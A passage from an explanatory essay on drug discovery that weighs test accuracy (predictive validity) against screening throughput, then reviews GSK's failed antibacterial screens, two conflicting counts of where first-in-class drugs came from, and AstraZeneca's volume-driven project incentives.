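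The expected merit of the top scorer is ρ times the expected highest score, which is 3.241 for 1,000 candidates, 3.852 for 10,000 and 4.384 for 100,000. The table multiplies these scores by three values of ρ as an illustration and does not come from a published study.

| Correlation of test with merit (ρ) | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
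| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 3.95 |

With ρ = 0.3, testing 100,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected merit from 0.97 to 1.32. Keeping to 1,000 candidates but using a slightly better test, with ρ = 0.4, raises it almost as much, to 1.30. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in a correlation as experimental noise, but regard a tenfold increase in throughput as a big improvement.

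Higher throughput helps much more when the test is accurate. At ρ = 0.9, the same hundredfold increase raises the expected merit from 2.92 to 3.95, three times the gain at ρ = 0.3. With 1,000 candidates, raising ρ by 0.1 adds 0.32 whatever its starting value, while testing ten times as many adds 0.61 times ρ. The two gains are equal when ρ is about 0.53, so on this measure a laboratory whose ρ is already higher would gain more from testing ten times as many candidates than from raising ρ by another 0.1.

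### How general the result is

Scannell and Bosley measured performance by positive predictive value and considered throughputs of up to ten million candidates. Over much of the range, a change of 0.1 in ρ had a larger effect than a tenfold change in throughput. When ρ was very low, raising throughput by several orders of magnitude had almost no effect. Throughput mattered most when the test was accurate and good candidates were extremely rare, about one in 100,000.

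In a follow-up paper, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) assume that one candidate in 1,000 is good and that a company tests 10,000 for each one it selects. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 then doubles the positive predictive value from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement from throughput alone, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates.

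The result depends on good candidates being rare. If 30% of candidates are good, even a test with ρ = 0.4 selects mostly good ones, so a better test helps less. The model is meant for searches in which fewer than about one candidate in ten would succeed. That covers laboratory and animal work but not the later human trials.

### Several tests in a row

Real projects use a series of tests, and each test changes the ratio of good to bad candidates:

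ratio after the test = ratio before the test × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

If 10 of 10,000 compounds are good, an assay that passes half of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones leaves 5 good and about 100 bad. An animal test that passes 80% of the remaining good ones and 20% of the bad ones then leaves 4 good and 20 bad. The assay improves the ratio of good to bad compounds 50-fold and the animal test improves it fourfold, or 200-fold together, from about 1:1,000 to 1:5.

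Although the effects of tests multiply, using more of them may not make up for poor accuracy. Scannell and Bosley compared some combinations, assuming that a tenth of the candidates are good and that each test on its own would pass a tenth. A single test with ρ = 0.9 requires 14 candidates for each good one it finds, two tests at 0.7 require 33, and three at 0.6 require 70. This is because the single test keeps about 71% of the good candidates, while the three weaker tests together keep about 14%. The single test also has a higher positive predictive value than either combination.

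One result is more favourable to throughput. Four tests with ρ = 0.3 raise the share of good candidates from 10% to 48%, although they require about 739 candidates per success and discard nearly 99% of the good ones. If candidates and tests are almost free, that may be acceptable. The result fits companies' hopes for robotic screening better than the results for a single poor test do.

Combining tests works only if their errors differ. In this example, the four tests correlate with each other at only 0.3. A company learns more from a binding assay and a toxicity test than from two similar binding assays. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a test can even lower the positive predictive value if the new test mostly repeats an earlier one and correlates only weakly with results in patients.

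Researchers usually judge an early test by whether it agrees with the next one, since results in patients come years later. A binding assay can therefore look successful because it agrees closely with a mouse experiment, even if neither predicts much about patients. The problem then doesn't show up until clinical trials.

### Choosing the candidates and choosing the test

According to the ratio formula, a company can improve its results by starting with a larger share of good candidates, which in drug research depends largely on target choice, or by using a test with a higher ρ.

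In the example of 10,000 compounds, if the company had picked a target for which 100 were good, the same two tests would leave 40 good compounds and about 20 bad ones. If it instead kept the original target but found an assay that still passed half of the good compounds and only 0.1% of the bad ones, about 4 good and 2 bad would remain after the second test, the same two-to-one ratio. A stricter threshold on the old assay could not achieve this, because it would also reject more of the good compounds.

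If the target has nothing to do with the disease, the ratio starts at zero and no test can raise it.

Scannell and Bosley mention that the starting ratio matters but set it aside, because other researchers had already written a lot about choosing which compounds to screen. Their numerical results are therefore about choosing tests. The results support a claim about target choice only to the extent that companies choose targets by ranking them on evidence, which then has its own ρ. The model does not help anyone think of a target that isn't already on the list.

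### What failures cost

Accuracy also matters because trials cost more than screening. Suppose, using invented figures, that each project costs $10 million in discovery and $90 million in trials, and that one project in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $1 billion on average. Making discovery ten times cheaper reduces that to $910 million, and even free discovery would only reduce it to $900 million. Doubling the success rate instead reduces it to $500 million.

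Raising the success rate from 10% to 11% would save about as much as making discovery ten times cheaper. If a better test doubled the success rate, the company could spend $110 million on discovery for each project, eleven times as much as before, and still break even.

The example assumes that cheaper discovery leaves the success rate unchanged. A company could use its savings to screen more compounds, which might raise the success rate a little with a poor test and a lot with a good one.

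Two published analyses used more realistic figures and reached similar conclusions. In 2010, Paul and co-authors combined typical costs, durations and success rates at large drug companies, and found that the cost of a new drug depended especially on success in Phase II. By their estimate, raising the Phase II success rate from 34% to 50% would cut the cost by about a quarter, from roughly $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, compared changes in time, success rate and cost at different stages. They concluded that clinical success rates have the largest effect, so choosing the right compound to take forward matters more than speed or cost.

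The two papers offer different practical lessons. Paul and co-authors looked for ways to repair the industry's productivity in general. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano asked where AI could help, and they criticised the field for working mainly on how to make a given compound. They thought it had given much less attention to which compound to make, judged by safety and efficacy in patients.

An analysis that simply assumes a higher success rate doesn't show how a company would achieve it. Scannell and Bosley object that frameworks like the one from 2010 ignore correlations between stages. For example, a stricter animal test changes which compounds enter Phase I and therefore how many fail there. A higher pass rate can also be a bad sign, because a company can always raise it by making the test easier.

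### Putting a price on a test

The usual way to value a drug in development has the same weakness. Investors multiply the expected reward by the probability of passing each remaining stage, then subtract the costs, each weighted by the chance of having to pay it. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, point out that the probability of passing a stage doesn't distinguish good drugs that pass from bad ones that pass. Two trials with the same pass rate get the same value, even if one is far more informative.

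Their alternative uses three quantities: the result a trial reports, the result it would have given without random error, and the drug's real capacity for technical and commercial success. The correlation between the last two is ρ. In their example of a single trial, the drug passes 39% of the time whatever the value of ρ. But raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a passing drug 18% more likely, in relative terms, to be profitable, while raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it only 1.5% more likely.

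Because this trial is lenient, the result differs from the earlier finding that accuracy and throughput reinforce each other. Only about 2.3% of drugs in the example are good enough to be profitable, but 39% pass, so even with a perfect test, at most about 6% of the drugs that pass would be good. At ρ = 0.8, the trial is already close to that limit. To benefit from a more accurate test, a company would also have to raise the threshold.

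Mellnik and Scannell also linked four trials in series, with pass rates chosen to resemble the industry's. About 5% of the candidates are good at the start. The share of good ones among the survivors rises to 6% after the first trial, then 11%, 24% and 38% after the next three. If every test has ρ = 0, some candidates still fail and others advance, but the share of good ones stays at 5%. High attrition therefore doesn't prove that a company is selecting well.

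They also argue that improving an early test helps less when a later test is weak, but the effect in their example is small. Raising the first stage's ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 improves the final chance of success by 7.6% when a later test is very poor and by 8.6% when it is very good.

Scannell and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2022 using the costs and success rates from the 2010 paper. They treated all the work before Phase I as a single test. In their calculation, raising that test's ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 was worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug the company launched. The exact values depend on assumptions, including that one candidate in a thousand is good and that the industry currently earns an 11% return.

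### Where the model could mislead

The bell curves affect the result. They have few extreme values, so the best score out of 100,000 is only about a third higher than the best out of 1,000. When Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes differed in predictable ways.

Drugs differ enormously in value, so their merit may well have more extreme values than it would under a bell curve. If it does, and measurement errors do not, the very highest scores will mostly belong to outstanding candidates, and screening more compounds will help more than the table indicates. If the errors have the extreme values instead, for instance because a few compounds glow by themselves and the detector records the glow as a hit, the highest scores will mostly be false alarms, and screening more compounds will produce more of them.

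In the model, throughput and accuracy are also separate, but a laboratory can sometimes trade one for the other. Repeating an assay raises ρ by reducing random error. Scannell and colleagues note that some assays correlate with themselves at less than 0.7 when researchers repeat them. Suppose an assay correlates with itself at 0.5 and with merit at 0.3. Running each compound four times and averaging the results raises the correlation with merit to 0.38. Testing 1,000 compounds four times each would then give a top scorer with an expected merit of about 1.2, compared with about 1.1 from testing 4,000 compounds once. Even endless repetition would raise ρ only to 0.42, because it removes only random error.

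Another simplification is that the pool of candidates is fixed. Chemists use the scores from one round to design the next, so computer predictions can guide them towards better compounds. In *DrugGym*, a computer simulation of this process with a limit of 200 molecules made, scoring 20 molecules by computer for each one tested raised the success rate from 0.07 to 0.73. The simulation held the error in the predictions fixed, so the gain came from scoring more molecules. But success in the simulation meant reaching a goal that its designers had defined. A real project would gain this much only if the predicted properties were the ones that matter in patients.

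### The difficulty of measuring ρ

To apply the model, a company would need to know ρ for its tests, and it usually doesn't. To measure ρ directly, researchers would have to give people a representative sample of drug candidates, including candidates that failed the test. In practice, only candidates that pass reach human trials, so nobody finds out how many good drugs the test rejected.

Trial results tend to understate a test's accuracy because only candidates that scored well on the test reach trials. If a test has ρ = 0.6 across all candidates, the correlation among the top-scoring tenth is only about 0.3. A company could easily conclude from its trial results that a useful test was nearly worthless. Small samples make accuracy even harder to judge. Scannell and colleagues say that it takes hundreds of candidates to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with confidence.

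Researchers can instead run drugs with known effects through a test and see whether it ranks them correctly. This works best for diseases that already have many treatments, where a company has less reason to invest. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* (2009) argues that when a disease has only a few weakly effective drugs, they are hardly enough to establish an animal model's predictive validity. The review adds that a model chosen mainly because its results match the known effects of existing drugs may miss drugs that work in a new way.

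Performance on a standard data set isn't a reliable substitute. Qiu, Xu and Wang (2026), in *From Benchmarks to the Bench*, compared computer models that predict which drugs bind to which proteins. The models scored similarly on standard data, but when they ranked a separate catalogue of molecules, pairs of models shared an average of only about two of their top ten. A laboratory that could afford to test ten molecules would test mostly different ones depending on which model it used, and the similar scores would give it little basis for choosing a model.

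Scannell and colleagues argue that rough estimates are still worth having. They recommend that experts compare each test with the human disease under four headings:

- how well it reproduces the biology
- how closely its doses and measurements match those of a clinical trial
- how carefully researchers run and report the experiments
- for which diseases and treatments it should be predictive

They would also ask experts for a numerical estimate with a range, such as a correlation of 0.7, probably between 0.4 and 0.8, because a rating of "4 out of 5" can mean almost anything. For Alzheimer's disease, one such scheme would take an expert several weeks to set up and another week or two to apply to each animal model.

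That costs little compared with a failed trial, but the paper offers little evidence that these ratings predict which tests will turn out to be right. It proposes checking the ratings against past projects, but this has not yet been done. Several co-authors work for or own shares in companies that could benefit from more spending on tests, and Scannell's consulting firm has clients that sell tests. These interests don't affect the mathematics, but they are a reason to want independent evidence for the recommendations.

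Companies could choose their animal tests more carefully. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 documents that sponsors give to doctors before Phase I trials. Fewer than a third tried to justify the choice of animal tests for efficacy, and none discussed the alternatives.

### Did the good tests put themselves out of work?

The model's table, read in reverse, shows that a drop in accuracy (ρ) from 0.4 to 0.3 would cancel almost all the benefit of testing a hundred times as many candidates. Determining whether accuracy really fell requires historical evidence.

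Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the average ρ of the tests in use has declined over time because the good tests succeeded. Good tests lead to drugs that later become cheap generics, which drive companies away from the disease, so the tests drop out of use even though they still work. Laboratory models of acid secretion became redundant in this way after they helped researchers find the H2 blockers and then the even more effective proton pump inhibitors. Poor tests don't lead to cures, so researchers keep using them for lack of anything better.

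Cancer research is the 2022 paper's main example of poor tests staying in use. From 1955, the US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells, and in 1985 it moved to 60 lines of human cancer cells. Researchers mostly ran short experiments on fast-growing cells. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. These tests led to drugs that cured some childhood leukaemias and other rare, fast-growing cancers, but did little for most patients with advanced disease. Companies kept many of the same kinds of test when they turned to drugs aimed at specific cancer genes, and the new drugs again worked well for the minority of cancers that resembled the laboratory models.

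In this case, ρ depended on which cancer the drug was for. The same cells could be a good test for leukaemia and a bad one for colon cancer. Researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rates affected the response to these drugs, so they could have foreseen this with a more careful comparison.

Unlike the explanation that robotic screening displaced better methods, the hypothesis can account for a decline that began long before the robots, because good tests could have been dropping out of use since the 1950s. The hypothesis is close to the low-hanging-fruit argument that Scannell has criticised. He and Bosley acknowledge this and suggest that the fruit may be the good tests themselves.

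Nobody has measured the average ρ of the tests in use in 1950, 1980 or 2010, so the hypothesis remains untested. Lower success rates in trials would not confirm it. If doctors and regulators demand better drugs, fewer candidates are good enough, and the positive predictive value falls even when ρ stays the same, as expected from the "better than the Beatles" argument. Scannell and Bosley point out this effect in their model.

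Success rates for particular diseases are similarly ambiguous. The 2022 paper cites an analysis by Shih and co-workers of about 10,000 drugs, in which every proton pump inhibitor for duodenal ulcers succeeded and every drug that blocked NMDA receptors failed in diseases of the brain's blood vessels. Researchers may have had good laboratory models of ulcers and bad ones of strokes, or proton pumps may have been a good target and NMDA receptors a bad one.

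A decline in accuracy also may not explain all of Eroom's law. With one good candidate in 1,000 and 10,000 candidates tested for each one selected, a fall in ρ from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce the positive predictive value from about 19% to about 2%. Even this very large loss of accuracy would raise the number of failures per success only about eightfold to tenfold. Most of the remaining tenfold rise in costs would need another explanation, such as larger trials.

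Even if average accuracy did fall, it could have fallen for two reasons. Good tests may have dropped out of use because they had already served their purpose, which was nobody's mistake. Scannell and Bosley suspect that companies also made bad trades, accepting less accurate tests because they were faster and cheaper. A manager can easily count the compounds screened and report the number to a superior, but can at best make an educated guess at ρ. Researchers at AstraZeneca have similarly criticised targets for the quantity of research. Only the bad trades would support a warning about judgment, and the model cannot separate the two causes.

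Researchers can also create new tests, as they did for hepatitis C. Drugs that attack the virus directly were impractical to develop until scientists got its RNA to copy itself reliably in cultured cells. Companies could then screen and improve compounds, and the resulting drugs transformed treatment.

Most of the profit went to the companies that owned the drugs. Patents protect a new molecule well, but once a test has shown that a target works, competitors can use that knowledge at little cost. Scannell and colleagues think this leaves private companies with too little reason to invest in better tests. They suggest groups of drug companies could share the cost, although most such collaborations so far have focused more on sharing data and setting standards.

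## What large-scale screening produced

Histories of successful drugs usually leave out the searches that found nothing. "Drugs for bad bugs", a 2007 paper by Payne and three co-authors, includes them. It reports the results of 70 high-throughput screens for new antibiotics that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) ran between 1995 and 2001.

### Seventy screens at GlaxoSmithKline

*Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) reports that nearly all the antibiotics in use today date from the 1940s to the 1960s or derive from compounds discovered then. Researchers found most of them by testing what soil bacteria produce, but over time they struggled to pick out new antibiotics among the ones they already knew.

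Genome sequencing gave companies another way to find drug targets. The number of sequenced microbial genomes grew from 3 to over 200 between 1995 and 2004, according to the review *Antibiotic Discovery*. Researchers compared genomes to find genes that harmful bacteria have and humans lack, since a drug aimed at the protein from such a gene should be less likely to hurt the patient. They then deleted the gene from the bacterium. If the bacterium died, the gene was *essential*, and its protein became a candidate target.

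Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*, summarise what happened to GSK's targets over seven years.

| Stage | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| Studied | over 300 |
| Found to be essential | 160 |
| Screened | 70 |
| Produced hits | 16 |
| Produced a lead | 5 |
| Still had a lead in development in 2007 | 1 |

GSK had ample throughput. According to *Pandemic preparedness*, it screened its bacterial targets against up to half a million compounds. Seventy screens of that size would total 35 million tests, which would take about 93 years at the rate Pfizer had reached in 1989.

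Vallance (2014), who ran GSK's research at the time, compared the 7% of the company's screens that gave leads with an industry average of 80% across all diseases. At the average rate, GSK's 70 screens would have given 56 leads instead of five. The industry figure may use a looser standard of success, but only 23% of GSK's screens gave any hits at all.

### Pfizer and AstraZeneca

Vallance also gave figures for Pfizer, which got four leads from 62 antibacterial screens, a rate of 6.5%. AstraZeneca ran 65 campaigns between 2001 and 2010, according to *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*. *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery* (Tommasi, Brown and colleagues, 2015), an account of that decade by AstraZeneca's researchers, names getting compounds into bacteria as one of the major scientific problems still to solve. *Are the physicochemical properties of antibacterial compounds really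 different from other drugs?* reviews the GSK and AstraZeneca programmes together and reports that hit rates were often low. Chemists usually failed to turn the hits they did get into good antibacterials, even when the hits strongly blocked the bacterial enzyme.

Together, the three companies ran 197 campaigns. These were not fully independent trials of the method, because all three companies drew on the same science and probably on similar kinds of compound. The companies learned little from each other during the work. AstraZeneca began its campaigns in the year GSK finished, and was six years into them when GSK's results came out.

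### Was it the target, the assay or the library?

The usual explanation is that the compounds could not get into the bacteria. Bacteria have a cell wall, and Gram-negative bacteria also have an outer membrane. Many bacteria also pump foreign molecules out or break them down, as *A High-Throughput Screen Identifies a New Natural Product with Broad-Spectrum Antibacterial Activity* explains. GSK mostly tested compounds against isolated enzymes, which have no wall or pumps, so the assays ranked compounds by only one of the properties an antibiotic needs. A later paper, *Identification of Small Molecule Inhibitors of Staphylococcus aureus RnpA*, calls GSK's experience a cautionary tale and concludes that screening still needs tests on whole cells.

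Poor penetration explains only part of the failure. A compound doesn't have to enter a cell to block an isolated enzyme, so penetration can't explain why 54 of the 70 screens gave no hits. Either the enzymes were hard to block with any small molecule, or GSK's collection didn't contain the right molecules.

Hopkins and colleagues blame the choice of targets, arguing that companies chose proteins for their biological importance and asked too late whether a drug could act on them. By their estimate, only about 15% of an organism's proteins show any sign that a drug-like compound could act on them, and about 19% of its genes are individually essential. If the two properties are unrelated, fewer than 3% of proteins have both. On the same assumption, 70 essential targets picked without regard to chemistry would include 10 or 11 that a drug could act on. GSK found hits for 16 and leads for five,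 which is roughly consistent with that estimate.

The test for essential genes could also miss good targets because many of the best antibiotics block several proteins at once. Penicillin and its relatives inhibit at least two proteins from one bacterial family, and a bacterium can lose more than one member of that family without visible effect. A search for single essential genes can therefore miss penicillin's targets. Hopkins and colleagues report that the early genomic projects did miss many of the targets of known antibiotics. Companies could have discovered this with little work by checking whether their method picked out targets that already had good drugs.

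Two people with inside knowledge of GSK's work disagree that the targets were the problem. Vallance's slides describe "plenty of good" antibacterial targets and a shortage of good leads. Pompliano, a co-author of the GSK paper who had since moved to Merck, makes a similar case in *Antibacterial discovery* (2007), a talk subtitled "It's not about the target". He reported that leads against any new target had been extremely scarce despite heavy spending on genomics and screening. The disagreement is partly about what makes a target good, since a protein can be vital to a bacterium and still have no pocket where a small molecule would bind.

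The assay was probably not the main fault, because screening whole bacteria did not work much better. Pfizer used a mixture of whole-cell and enzyme screens and did no better than GSK. *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* describes a later GSK screen of about 1.7 million compounds on living *Shigella*, a cause of dysentery. The researchers had hoped to find new compounds as well as new uses for old ones, but the treatment they put forward was an existing antibiotic.

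The remaining possible cause is the library of compounds that companies screened. These collections were "biased" towards compounds that behave well in human cells, according to *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery*, a 2024 review. The review suggests that unsuitable compounds hindered the search more than screening against a target did. This would explain why the same companies could find leads against human proteins but not bacterial ones.

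A more recent screen changed both the assay and the library. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit, obtained 48,015 compounds from three Japanese companies. It chose 38,415 of them using rules about which molecules enter Gram-negative bacteria and stay there, and it tested all of them on living, drug-resistant bacteria from two especially difficult species. Bradford (2024), in *48,015 → 0*, reports two confirmed hits and no leads.

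That was a small screen by industry standards. With no leads from 48,015 compounds, the true rate could still be as high as one in 16,000. At that rate, screening half a million compounds would produce about 30 leads. The partnership has since tested another 192,000 compounds, and 22 of its 70 projects were still active in 2024.

Other approaches to finding antibiotics also did badly. Bradford mentions companies that used detailed structures of the ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins, to design antibiotics on a computer but found no candidate for human trials. In 2015, researchers announced a promising natural antibiotic from soil bacteria that could not previously be grown in the lab, but it had not advanced in the clinic. Finding a substance that kills bacteria and is safe to swallow or inject may be very hard, and a company that skipped high-throughput screening might not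 have found any more antibiotics.

GSK's record is good evidence that throughput could not make up for a wrong target, assay or library, but weaker evidence that GSK's managers chose badly. Specialists who know the results still disagree about which choice was wrong, so it would have been difficult to choose better in 1995.

### What combinatorial chemistry put on the shelves

Much of the growth in company libraries came from combinatorial chemistry. In the mid-1990s, companies assumed that their collections contained something resembling an antibiotic. The review *Antibacterial Discovery* calls this the "fatal assumption". Natural antibiotics are often larger and far more complicated than anything chemists can readily assemble from building blocks.

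*High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery*, a 2018 review, reports that combinatorial libraries and high-throughput screening worked well for drugs that act on human cells but repeatedly failed to produce broad-spectrum antibiotics. The review attributes the failure to the compounds' poor penetration of bacteria, the limited range of structures in the libraries, and the rules companies used to select compounds. Chemists often prefer molecules that satisfy the "rule of five", a rough guide to the size and greasiness of drugs that people can take by mouth, and antibiotics tend to break it.

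The reviews disagree about how bad the libraries were. *Antibacterial Discovery* says that most of the compounds failed both the rule of five and the rules for entering Gram-negative bacteria, which would make them poor starting points for any drug. The 2018 review describes them as well suited to human targets but poorly suited to bacteria. Screening has succeeded in other diseases, which supports the second view, although the compounds that succeeded may have come from older parts of the collections.

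Making compounds in all combinations produces many similar molecules. A million compounds with the same core may cover less chemistry than a thousand unrelated ones. Companies responded by choosing compounds for their collections more carefully. Chemists usually make a molecule heavier and greasier as they improve it, so a screening compound should start out small, typically below 400 daltons (about 400 times the mass of a hydrogen atom). The collection should also include a few similar compounds for each one, so that chemists can see at once whether a change in structure changes the effect. It should leave out compounds known to be toxic or to interfere with many kinds of assay.

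These rules reduce the number of compounds and raise the share worth testing. In Scannell and Bosley's model, that improves the starting ratio of good candidates to bad ones. But the rules help only if they suit the problem. A filter built for drugs that enter human cells may remove compounds that could enter a bacterium, and the partnership's screen showed that the rules for Gram-negative bacteria are still unproven.

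At the same time, DNA tags made very large libraries practical again. GSK has used over 40 types of chemical reaction to build more than 100 DNA-encoded libraries containing billions of different molecules. These libraries greatly increase the number of compounds that can be tested against an isolated protein. In GSK's antibacterial screens, results from this step were the least connected to killing bacteria.

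### Two counts of where new drugs came from

Records from single companies cover only part of the industry. Other researchers have started from the list of approved drugs and traced each one to its origin. *How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) took this approach, and its results looked bad for the methods that companies had spent the most on.

"How were new medicines discovered?" (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) covers 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Of these, 75 were *first-in-class*, meaning they worked in a way no earlier drug had. Fifty of the 75 were small molecules, the kind of drug that chemists make, and the rest were biologics. *Target-based* discovery, which begins with a chosen protein, produced 17 of the small molecules. *Phenotypic screening*, which looks for a useful effect in cells or animals without a chosen target, produced 28.

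Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), who worked at the drug company Novartis, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*. They counted 113 first-in-class drugs approved between 1999 and 2013, and attributed 78 to target-based discovery and only eight to phenotypic screening.

| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
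| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules, target-based | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules, phenotypic screening | 28 | 7 |
| Small molecules, from a known compound without a target | included in the 28 | 25 |
| Biologics | 25 | 34 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |

Much of the difference comes from how the papers define "screening". Eder and colleagues reserve the term for tests of a large number of compounds, mostly chosen at random. They classify a drug separately, as *chemocentric*, if its discoverers had no target but started from a substance already known to be active, such as the active ingredient of a medicinal plant. One example is varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. It was developed from cytisine, a natural substance whose nicotine-like activity researchers had known about since 1912. Swinney and Anthony count varenicline as a product of phenotypic screening.

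Biologics account for another part of the gap. Swinney and Anthony kept them separate, while Eder and colleagues counted 33 of the 34 as target-based, because an antibody against a chosen protein also begins with a target. Leaving out biologics and merging the chemocentric and phenotypic groups narrows target-based discovery's lead in the later count from 78 against 8 to 45 against 32.

The rest of the difference comes from the choice of drugs and years. The two lists differ even for the decade they share. The earlier list includes the antibiotic linezolid and the antipsychotic aripiprazole as first-in-class products of phenotypic screening, but the later list includes neither. Eder and colleagues also added five years in which first-in-class approvals were frequent and mostly target-based. Those years account for 46 of their 113 drugs.

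Similar problems affect antibiotics. Bradford cites a 2023 review that lists the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline as the only antibiotic approved since 2000 to come from a screen. Eder and colleagues credit phenotypic screening with bedaquiline and with daptomycin, which the FDA approved in 2003.

### Did the new methods need more time?

Swinney and Anthony considered whether target-based methods were too new to have had their full effect by 2008, but saw little sign of a delay in the running totals for the two approaches. Eder and colleagues found stronger evidence of one. The median time from the first publication about a drug's target, mechanism or chemical family to its approval was 22 years. Gene cloning, high-throughput screening and genome sequencing became established between about 1985 and 2000, so many drugs that depended on them would not have reached the market until after 2008.

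Of the 33 drugs that Eder and colleagues traced to work without a target, all but four came from projects that began before 1985. Companies switched quickly to target-based work in the mid-1980s, so the later shortage of drugs from the older approach may only mean that companies had stopped trying it. The count can't show what the older approach would have produced with another 20 years of good funding.

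Eder and colleagues also suggest that the newer approach may be faster. Target-based drugs took a median of eight years from patent publication to approval, compared with 16 for the others. Part of this difference must come from the period the list covers. A project that started in 1995 can appear on a list ending in 2013 only if it finished within 18 years, while a project from 1970 could take more than 40. Because target-based projects tended to start later, the slow ones had not finished in time to be included.

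### The case for high-throughput screening

Neither count separates drugs found by high-throughput screening from those found in other ways, because a team can choose a target and then work from a known compound, or use robots to run a phenotypic screen. Eder and colleagues give enough detail to do so. Of the 77 small molecules they could classify, 18 (23%) came from high-throughput screening against a target, seven from phenotypic screening and six from rational design. Another 43 came from known compounds, with or without a target.

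Later figures are higher. Sygnature Discovery's *Developing Effective Hit-Finding Strategies* (2023) cites two analyses, from 2018 and 2023, that together traced the origins of 222 compounds. Nearly half started from a known compound and almost a third from high-throughput screening. Sygnature sells drug discovery services, but it reports that Genentech and Roche found much the same in their own projects.

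In 2011, specialists in screening complained that critics were wrongly blaming the technique for falling productivity and for stifling creativity. They described it as one proven tool among several, and essential for finding new families of compounds. The discoveries they cited included maraviroc, which stops HIV from using a protein on human cells, and sitagliptin, a diabetes drug. Both are on Eder and colleagues' list of first-in-class drugs.

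The defence is most convincing for new chemical families. A team that works only from known compounds needs somebody to have found a suitable one already. Few of the drugs that Eder and colleagues traced to work without a target block kinases, a family of enzymes involved in many cancers, or proteases, another enzyme family. They think this is probably because few suitable compounds existed before the 1980s. They also ask when the industry would have run out of starting points without the new techniques, though they call the question "rather academic".

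Hepatitis C shows what screening can do with a good assay. Once scientists could copy the virus's RNA in cultured cells, robots made it practical to test very large numbers of compounds. Eder and colleagues mention inhibitors of NS5A, a viral protein, as promising compounds that came from phenotypic screens and had reached late-stage trials by 2014. Better testing and higher throughput worked together here, as the model in the previous section predicts for an accurate test.

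Using living cells does not by itself make a test accurate. In a *reporter gene assay*, researchers alter cells so that they give off a signal, such as light, when a particular gene switches on. Companies and universities ran many of these screens, especially in the mid to late 1990s, but Eder and colleagues found no first-in-class drug that came from one. They also point out that a phenotypic screen typically yields thousands of active compounds, many of them toxic or active for the wrong reason, and that researchers choosing which to pursue usually rank them by potency alone.

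Swinney and Anthony also counted 164 *followers*, drugs that work in the same way as an earlier drug. Target-based discovery produced 83 of them and phenotypic screening 30. Once an earlier drug has shown that acting on a protein helps patients, a company can search for better compounds without guessing which protein matters. Fast methods seem to have done best where somebody had already made the difficult choice of target. Followers are also more likely to face the "better than the Beatles" problem, so some of these drugs may have added little for patients.

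### The missing attempts

All these counts start from successes, so they leave out screens that led to no approved drug. None of the leads from GSK's 70 antibacterial screens had become an approved first-in-class drug by 2013, so Eder and colleagues' figures omit the entire programme. The same must be true of most other screens. The published totals don't show how many screens companies ran to get the 18 drugs, so the success rate could be about one in 11 (if they ran 200) or one in 280 (if they ran 5,000).

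Nobody counted the projects behind the comparison between phenotypic and target-based work either. Swinney and Anthony found it striking that phenotypic screening produced 28 successes to target-based screening's 17 in a period when most effort went into target-based work. If companies ran ten target-based projects for every phenotypic one, the phenotypic projects were about 16 times as productive, but if they ran equal numbers, the ratio was only 1.6. Many of the phenotypic successes also started decades before that period, when the balance of effort was different.

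Even a full list of attempts would not show what would have happened without high-throughput screening. Chemists might have reached some of the same drugs by modifying known compounds, as James Black did when he started from isoprenaline. They might have found others years later or not at all. The money could also have gone into slower tests on tissues and animals, and counting approved drugs can't show what those tests would have found.

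Eder and colleagues view target-based discovery more favourably than most critics do, but they still describe the industrial style of the late 1990s as a mistake. Companies divided discovery into a sequence of steps and tried to speed up each one, assuming that more projects and experiments would produce more drugs. Eder and colleagues report that by 2014 the industry had largely backed away from this approach because it seemed to have reduced creativity and productivity. They wanted to keep the screening machines and compound collections but use them with assays that better reflect the disease.

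## Whether choosing better targets raised success rates

If poor choices held drug research back, a company that chose better should have had more of its drugs succeed without testing more compounds. AstraZeneca tried to choose better when it reorganised its research in 2011. BioPharma Dive cites a 2014 analysis that found the company had spent $38.2 billion on research over ten years and launched four new drugs, about $9.6 billion per drug. Pfizer had launched ten for $77 billion.

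### Rewarding volume at AstraZeneca

In 2014, AstraZeneca researchers published a review of the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) summarises its findings. The company had judged teams by how many compounds they had in active testing, so teams pushed forward any candidate that met the minimum standard of evidence. AstraZeneca got an unusually large share of its compounds through Phase I by industry standards, then lost an unusually large share in Phase II.

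Some important projects also had back-up molecules to replace the main candidate if it failed. These were often minor variations on the candidate, and the teams had no reason to expect them to do any better. One project had seven back-ups, but they were worth little more than one because all seven failed in preclinical tests from the same toxic effect.

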